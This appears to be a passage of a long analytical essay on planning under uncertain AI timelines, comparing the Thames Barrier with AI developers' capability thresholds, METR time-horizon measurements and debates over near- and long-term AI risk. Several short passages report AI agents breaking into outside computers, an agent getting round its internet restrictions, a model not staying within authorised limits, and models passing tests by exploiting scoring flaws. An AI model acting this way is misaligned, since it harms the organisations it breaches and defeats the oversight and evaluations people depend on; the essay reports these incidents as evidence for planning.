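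The barrier may be wearing out early. If it closes too often, engineers have too little time to maintain it, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Ramsbottom and Reeder had assumed 70. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it was closing more often than expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build.

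If the officials are right about the wear and the building time, the agency should decide sometime between 2020 and 2030 instead of by 2040, and part of that period has already passed. The agency said publicly only that it was assessing its options, so 2070 is still the official date. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that some people inside the agency doubt it can raise the upstream walls in time, because so many landowners have to agree. Higher walls would let more tides pass safely, so the barrier would close less often. Delaying the walls therefore makes the gates wear out faster and brings the larger decision forward.

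Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that monitoring might reveal a change too late for a proper response. They advised planners to stay in close touch with climate researchers and to shorten the lead time by doing some design work early. According to a University of Southampton project on sea-level rise, an adaptive plan works only if someone detects that the rise is accelerating, acts promptly and still has time to build. The Thames plan has at least given officials regular opportunities to change their dates, which they did in 2023.

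### Capability thresholds in AI

The leading AI developers have adopted a version of this method. In policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company names dangerous capabilities, defines the thresholds at which they would become serious, and commits to safeguards at each one. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a system is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A system is "Critical" if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

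A company using thresholds like these has to start work well before it reaches them. If securing its computers against theft of a model takes 18 months and the relevant capability doubles every four months, the company has to start when the capability is about 1/23 of the threshold. The Environment Agency can see its threshold coming for decades, but companies describe most of their thresholds in words, with no scale for measuring how far below "Critical" a system is. A developer instead tests each new model and judges whether it has reached the threshold.

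Using near-term measurements to decide when to act can leave little time, as OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds show. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, which it had not done at any earlier launch. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model, about seven months after it first launched a model as High.

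The thresholds led OpenAI to pause work, limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A developer can do these things in days or weeks, but replacing vulnerable software often takes years. Hospitals and water companies that took the High rating as their signal to start had seven months, so they needed an earlier trigger than the one OpenAI set for itself.

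Anthropic weakened the link between trigger and action in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. It may seldom have such a lead, since the AI Futures Project's grading of its 2025 forecasts put the leading American companies at most about two months apart.

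Anthropic's change has a reasonable defence. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability arrives almost as soon, and the careful company has less influence over how people use it. But a pledge that lapses in a close race gives no protection when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also can't plan around it, because they don't know in advance whether the company will think its lead is large enough to stop.

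Several companies halted work in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

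OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That decision came closer to a working trigger, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model. An incident comes too late to be a good trigger for preventing the harm it causes, but it can still warn of something worse.

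### When the measurement fails

METR's time horizon is the AI measure closest to a sea-level gauge. METR fits a curve to each system's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey included the version that uses an 80% success rate. The time horizon is a single number that can keep doubling, so it suits the warning-time formula well.

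METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but several 2026 estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. Anyone who had used the older rate to predict when a trigger would be reached would have had much less time than they expected.

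Then in May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. A 20-hour trigger, such as the ministry's for its conversion course, would fall in the range where measurements are unreliable.

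How METR treats cheating can matter even more. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored such attempts. That is a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of warning time at four months per doubling. If officials had set a trigger at 40 hours, the lower estimate would be almost two doublings below it and the higher estimate nearly three doublings above it.

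Smaller errors matter much less. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a 20% reduction shifts the date of a trigger by only about 1.3 months. A trigger can use a rough measure if the errors are much smaller than k, but people have to agree on what the measure counts, however precise it is.

Planners can decide beforehand what to do if a measurement fails. Under OpenAI's precautionary ratings, for example, the company starts safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This causes more false alarms, but it keeps a broken test from delaying action. The Thames plan reduces the same risk by tracking ten indicators, so the agency can still use the others if one record is faulty. The ministry could likewise act when any two of three things happen: AI passes a bookkeeping test, more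 firms let it keep their accounts, or vacancies for junior bookkeepers fall.

### Slowing development to gain time

Slowing the technology lengthens warning time. If a capability doubles every eight months instead of every four, a trigger with k = 8 gives 24 months of warning instead of 12. At the four-month rate, getting 24 months would require lowering the trigger to 64 times below the level of concern. A pause that begins before the warning time runs out extends it by the length of the pause.

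Calls for slower development grew in 2026. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Independent evaluators could make the measurements behind a trigger more trustworthy, though they wouldn't slow development by themselves.

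If the leading company is two months ahead and stops alone, the world gains at most two months before the next company reaches the same capability. A useful slowdown therefore needs several companies, and probably several countries, to agree and to check on each other. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

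Opponents also expect companies to catch up after a pause, since they could keep buying chips and planning experiments during it, and progress might then be faster than before. Suppose a six-month pause begins when a capability is three doublings below the level of concern. If the capability doubles every four months after the pause, as it did before, the warning time rises from 12 months to 18. If it doubles every three months, the warning time is 15 months. If it doubles every two months, the warning time is 12 months, the same as without a pause. Supporters can reply that even then, people would have had six months to work on safeguards while the systems stayed as they were.

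Slower progress has drawbacks too. Wildavsky's complaint about delayed drugs also applies to delaying AI that might help discover drugs, and the people harmed by the delay are hard to identify. The benefit of slowing down also depends on how others use the extra time. The ministry would gain nothing from a year's pause if it waited until the year was over to agree its standards.

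## Dividing effort between early and late arrival dates

People who work on the effects of advanced AI also must choose projects without knowing how long they have before transformative AI arrives. A young researcher could spend the next year advising a government on an AI bill, or begin a five-year doctorate. The doctorate might make her far more useful in 2035, or transformative AI might arrive before she finishes.

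One way to choose is to give each scenario a weight:

weight = probability × leverage

A scenario's leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario happens, and its weight is its probability times its leverage. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and an hour of work does three times as much good in that case as it would if AI came later. The early scenario then has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the late one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early scenario has 43% of the total weight. If an hour did ten times as much good in the early scenario, that share would be 71%. Two people who agree on the dates can therefore still have good reasons to do different work.

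### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued that people should hold broad AI timelines instead of debating whether timelines are short or long. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Experts have studied the same evidence for years and still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, and Ord sees no good reason to assume that.

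Individual experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. In early 2026 even Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top human experts ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The single likeliest year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Ord divided this distribution by American presidential term:

| Period | Kokotajlo's probability that the AI arrives then |
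|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, 2029 to 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, 2033 to 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord thinks much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of a distribution like this. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both are right on Ord's own distribution.

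The numbers in the table were soon out of date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even the low end of that range is above the 28% Kokotajlo had given for a period one year longer. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

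Other forecasters moved less or disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Later in November, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation was 2040, put it at around 20%.

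Kokotajlo's changing forecasts are a reason to keep the distribution wide. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians. His 2018 median was roughly 2070, a figure his colleagues inferred from a probability he had given for 2040. It fell to 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to December 2030 by January 2026. Part of the movement comes from changes in his definitions. Still, someone who replanned their career around each new median would have changed direction several times in eight years.

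### Hedging and slow projects

Ord concludes from a broad distribution of possible arrival dates that people should hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, though he says he can't be sure because nobody knows the full range of their work.

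Ord also wants more slow projects, which are useful only if AI takes longer to arrive. His examples include founding a research field, building an organisation, training students and writing books. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who give part of their income to charity. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord that he hoped to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AI would arrive too soon for it to matter. He now meets people who say it led them to work on large risks.

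All three examples are successes, chosen by someone who took part in two of them. Many new organisations never grow, and many books don't change anyone's career. The examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but not how often they do.

Late arrival would also change which work is useful. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, different companies may lead, the United States will have a different president, and China may have built its own chip industry under American export controls. Ord therefore advises people planning for late dates to put less effort into approaches designed around today's companies and politicians.

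### A quick project against a slow one

Suppose someone can do either a quick project or a slow one. The quick project yields 1 unit of good, or L units if AI arrives within five years. The slow project yields nothing if AI arrives within five years and M units if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of early arrival,

expected value of the quick project = 0.2L + 0.8

expected value of the slow project = 0.8M

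The slow project is better when 0.8M is greater than 0.2L + 0.8, or

M > 1 + 0.25L

If effort is equally valuable in the early and late scenarios (L = 1), the slow project only has to yield 1.25 times as much as the quick one. Ord makes the same allowance for a book that takes five years. The slow project has to yield 1.75 times as much if L is 3, and 3.5 times as much if L is 10.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because it is often several times better than their next one. A slow project three times as good as the quick one would pass the test at L = 3 and fail at L = 10.

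If the probability of early arrival is p, the condition is M > 1 + pL/(1 − p). The table shows how good the slow project must be to meet it.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |

If there is a 50% chance of early arrival, only exceptional slow projects are worth starting, unless leverage is about the same in both scenarios. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's November view and thinks early effort counts three times as much should require a slow project to be more than four times as good as a fast one. Someone who accepts Ord's dates can settle for a much smaller advantage.

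Slow projects often yield more when AI comes early than the example assumes. A doctoral student can advise officials, organise other students or publish something useful in her second year. If the slow project yields s units even when AI comes early, the condition at 20% becomes M > 1 + 0.25(L − s). With L at 3 and s at 1, the threshold falls from 1.75 to 1.5.

### Why effort may count for more if AI comes early

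Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the arguments on whether work has more leverage if AI arrives early or late. The main argument for early dates is that if AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's work matters more. If it takes twenty years, governments and universities will probably have joined in.

Planning for an early arrival date is easier than planning for a late one. Someone preparing for 2028 can be fairly confident about which companies, countries and training methods will matter, while someone preparing for 2045 has to guess. Preparing for an early date also leaves time to change course if the technology arrives later than expected, which people surprised by an early arrival do not have.

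The danger itself may also be concentrated in the early scenario, because people would have had less time to make AI safe. This argument depends on how bad someone expects things to be, and Delaney points out that it reverses for pessimists. A simple model shows why. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve as effort increases. A little extra effort then changes the chance of success in proportion to

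P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of disaster. The product is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when disaster is either very unlikely or almost certain. With invented figures:

| | Disaster if AI comes early | Disaster if AI comes late | Effect of effort, early | Effect of effort, late | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.048 | 4.4 |
| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | 0.048 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

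The optimist should work mostly on early arrival, since a late one will probably go well anyway, while the pessimist should work on late arrival, since an early one is nearly hopeless. With these values, the threshold for M in the quick-and-slow example is 2.1 for the optimist and 1.05 for the pessimist. So being more worried about AI doesn't always make near-term work more urgent.

Delaney also argues for planning for late dates because many people who work on AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as international agreements that depend on earlier ones, also can't be sped up by adding people. And people who think the current American administration is unlikely to regulate AI may do better by planning for a later one.

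Delaney found it hard to weigh these arguments against each other, but thought the case for early dates was slightly stronger. He suggested that people act as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of their distribution, the date by which they think it has a 30% chance of arriving. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, that date was around the start of 2029, nearly two years before the median. Delaney called his own advice very simplistic, because in principle people should weigh their impact across every date. He also thought people with identical timelines should specialise differently, with staff at AI companies working on very early dates and school pupils on later ones.

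### How much the future is worth at each date

MacAskill and Mia Taylor think these arguments leave something out. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note, they point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. If r is the amount by which someone can reduce the chance of takeover, and V is the expected value of a future without one, then

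value of the work = r × V

One comparison covers three possible dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, an American company in today's leading group probably does it, progress afterwards is very fast, and governments have barely begun to use AI. If it happens in 2035, China could be ahead, and society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. If it happens in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, progress after automation is probably slower, and researchers have had almost twenty more years to think.

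To estimate V, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chances of getting past four obstacles, assuming for each one that AI had not taken over and that the world had passed the obstacles above it in the table. They then multiplied the four chances.

| Chance that the world | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
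| avoids rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| avoids other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| gives power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| avoids later failures to improve or reconcile those values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

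By Taylor's figures, the future is worth about 30% more with arrival in 2035 than on the early date, and by MacAskill's about 50% more. The early date scores lower mainly because a small group could more easily seize power during very fast progress, and 2045 scores lower mainly because Taylor and MacAskill expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Their note gives the product of Taylor's four estimates for 2045 as 0.14, but they multiply to 0.16, which cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

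MacAskill's estimates of the value of the future are only about a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's, but the ratios between dates are similar, and only the ratios matter for choosing a date. They had little confidence even in the ratios, and wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the early date first.

On this estimate, if the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If they thought 2035 was twice as likely, the threshold would be about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

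MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well pass this test. With so little time, skilled people would be the scarce resource, and this group already knows the field and the companies involved. Funders, however, can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in a year or two, because someone has to found the projects and train the staff. By 2035 there would be more organisations to fund, and perhaps AI researchers that funders could employ in huge numbers without recruiting people. So MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035.

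Their answer changes again for work on what follows a safe transition, such as preventing coups or improving public debate. This work matters only if AI doesn't take over, so its value is the chance of avoiding takeover times the improvement it makes. They expect that chance to be higher with later arrival dates, because safety research will have grown and progress will probably be slower. They don't know whether the achievable improvement would be larger or smaller. People would understand the problems better, but today's safety researchers have close ties to the leading companies and might have little influence over a Chinese or government project. They tentatively recommend planning for dates like 2045.

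Growth in resources also favours putting effort into later arrival dates. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Its members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and it supplies many AI safety workers. If that growth continued, the community would be about 2 to 6 times larger in 2035 than in 2027, and about 6 to 55 times larger in 2045. They accept that movements can also die out or change their values.

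### Whether to take a master's degree

A post on the blog Multiplier applied leverage to one person's decision about whether to do a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until 2036, after which the rest of her record would matter more. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The two options are then equal, because 5 × 1.4 = 7.

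The blogger then replaced the single date with a distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since many will come before or after any one milestone. He used rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Skipping the degree lets her contribute to periods worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Taking it gives 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. The years after 2036 count the same either way.

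Adding leverage reverses the result. The blogger assumed that effort counts three times as much before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. Skipping the degree then scores 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90, while taking it still scores 63. He scaled the weights to add up to 100%, which put 44% before 2029, 24% in 2029–2032, 19% in 2033–2036 and 13% later.

The decision depends almost entirely on the factor of three. If m is the leverage of work before 2029, the two options tie when 15m + 45 = 63, so the degree is better only if m is below 1.2. The blogger adapted his multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and said they were quite possibly "totally wrong."

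### Which inputs anyone has measured

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. This finding was the largest single reason the AI Futures group changed its forecasts in November.

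METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up. That matters because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the next advances even sooner. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

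Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecasts using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He says their research tasks are much messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of tasks AI could finish at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. He used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies.

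A forecast also needs assumptions that connect the measurements to a date. In August the AI Futures Project described a simple model of when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. It takes how many times faster programmers work with AI, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed of 2 times, a doubling every 5 months and a required speed of 20 times. The number of months left is therefore

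5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21

which points to about May 2028. The present speed is uncertain, though. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times in a survey, which would cut the wait to 13 months. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that too low, and 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. Kokotajlo chose 2 after weighing these and other sources.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2029 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past then, their overall probability is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. The 45% figure is the relevant one for choosing a career, and the 60% figure for deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown.

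Nobody has comparable measurements of leverage. The factor of three came from a repurposed survey, and MacAskill and Taylor described several of their estimates of the future's value as "illegible guesses". Ord's estimate of five years for a book is based on how long publishing takes, but nobody has counted how often books, new fields or doctorates are worth the wait. In the quick-and-slow example, then, p is based on some evidence, M is a personal judgement and L is mostly a guess, even though L can change the answer as much as p can.

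### Dividing the effort of a whole field

One person may have to choose, but a field with thousands of workers can cover several dates. If each additional worker did the same amount of good, everyone should work on whichever scenario had the larger weight. In practice the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. Suppose each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same amount of good, multiplied by that scenario's weight. The best share x for the early scenario then maximises

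w₁ ln(x) + w₂ ln(1 − x)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the early and late scenarios, and the answer is x = w₁/(w₁ + w₂). With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the field should put 43% of its effort into early arrival and 57% into late.

Turning the blogger's 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% into shares of a field's effort therefore assumes diminishing returns of this kind. It also risks counting neglect twice. If his factor of three already gives extra weight to an early arrival because few people will have worked on it, that extra weight should shrink as more people work on it.

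Timing is another reason to favour early dates. Suppose a team of fixed size thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 6 years or in 12. If it divides its first six years equally and AI doesn't arrive, it will have spent nine years on the late scenario by year 12 and only three on the early one. To give each scenario six years, it would have to spend all of the first six on early arrival. That works only if preparation for the late date can wait, and a project with an eight-year lead time can't start in year six and be ready by year 12.

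Nobody has measured how the field divides its effort now, though Delaney suggested analysing it. The blogger at Multiplier thought the current division might not be far from his own figures. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more.

Some work is useful whether AI arrives early or late. MacAskill and Taylor note that research aimed at an early arrival also builds a community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Mowshowitz similarly rejects plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, as well as plans that work only if they don't. But work aimed at an early arrival can't replace all the preparation for a later one. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would take years to build and would matter most if China was leading by the time AI research was automated.

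## The dispute over which deserves more attention

A field can divide its effort between early and late dates by weighing probability and leverage. Public argument about AI is usually over the blunter question of whether anyone should spend time on distant, uncertain AI at all while existing systems are already doing harm.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists, who want attention to go to AI that exists or soon will, and futurists, who want it to go to later AI that could transform society. He traced the presentists to the years after AI's founders failed to build the human-level machines they had predicted, when most researchers turned to narrow problems they could solve and test. Some worried that talk of human-level machines would make the field less respectable.

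### The case for putting present harms first

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that worry about superintelligent machines distracted people from discrimination by existing software. One of her examples was software for assessing criminals in the United States, whose racial bias led to harsher sentences for Black Americans. That harm can be seen without a forecast, and a court could stop using the software immediately. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, added that experts had been warning about such harms for many years before the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made headlines with his fears about far more capable systems.

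Presentists also doubt that the distant risks are urgent. In May 2023 many AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website fast.ai, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Nuclear war was urgent because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it an imminent threat, and climate change because it had very likely already begun. The article argued that if the signatories believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once.

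Urgency depends on how soon the harm will come, but also on lead time, which that objection leaves out. A danger twenty years away is urgent today if the defence against it takes twenty years to build, which is why London's flood planners are already choosing sites for a barrier they expect to need in 2070.

Not all presentists think AI's near-term effects will be mild. Frank Diana, the principal futurist at Tata Consultancy Services, is a presentist in Baum's sense despite his job title. According to Chicago's Morning Answer's *Futurist Frank Diana*, a radio station's account of an interview, he said that predictions of extinction distract from what AI will do in the next several years. But he also rejected Sam Altman's reassurance that people will adapt as they did to the industrial revolution. He pointed to the Luddites, who rose against the new machinery in 1811, and to the long periods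 of misery and displacement before most people gained.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

In 2023 Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of extinction does damage. The journal's editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

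*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this dispute with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophes that AI might cause, its immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

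Reading headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected their ratings of immediate harms.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | not asked | not asked |
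| 2 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | not reported | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant after correction for the many tests. The fall of 0.42, which presentists would expect, just missed the usual threshold. In Study 3, more people answered the same question, and the result was a small rise instead. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Unlike Study 2, though, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every harm instead of one. "Do not distract" in the paper's title is a little stronger than its text, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

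People in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes, so reading alarming headlines does not seem to stop people from caring about biased software.

A survey can't settle the larger question of whether institutions neglect one danger when they attend to the other, because a respondent can report high concern about both. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on sentencing software, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

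*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines institutions, breaking the distraction argument into separate claims and checking each against events up to 2024. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment in one year, to $25.2 billion, more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives dominate policy debates, as they did in tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems.

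These cases show that lawmakers still act on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a few well-known cases are a poor sample. One member of the team also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on advanced AI. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some real trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little about the dangers futurists fear. Counting hearings, staff and grants on each subject over several years would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it.

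### The case for starting early on distant changes

Some of Baum's futurists are scientists who want to build general intelligence for its own sake. The others argue from ethics that if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than people alive now. On this view, even an unlikely event centuries away outweighs almost anything that affects only the present if it could alter the whole future. Baum noted the irony that the principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias in sentencing also leads these futurists to disregard that bias.

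The futurists' conclusion doesn't require anyone to care about distant generations, however. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals already follow this rule when they treat many people with indigestion as possible heart patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

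Price compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the chance was about one in 100. With a crew of seven, the engineers' estimate meant 0.07 expected deaths per launch. Price suggests that an acceptable risk from AI should be no higher than commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. But one chance in 10 million of killing all eight billion people alive would still mean 800 expected deaths. He concludes that people who want to set the risk aside carry the burden of proof, and that Nature's editors had nothing like the certainty they would need.

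Arguments of this form face a well-known problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability of an enormous loss always deserves a response, anyone can demand one by inventing a large enough loss. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction, if AI reached human-level intelligence, at 5%. That figure is an opinion about an unprecedented event, and forecasts of such events have the weakest record. But even if it is fifty times too high, the probability would be 0.1%, which is still far above Price's threshold.

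A more practical objection is that knowing a danger deserves attention doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* accepts that extreme risks are worth preparing for, but argues that the worries are so abstract that it is hard to see how they should guide decisions today. It also criticizes people focused on present harms for tending to react to scandals, because repairing the damage afterwards becomes less feasible as AI spreads into more important systems.

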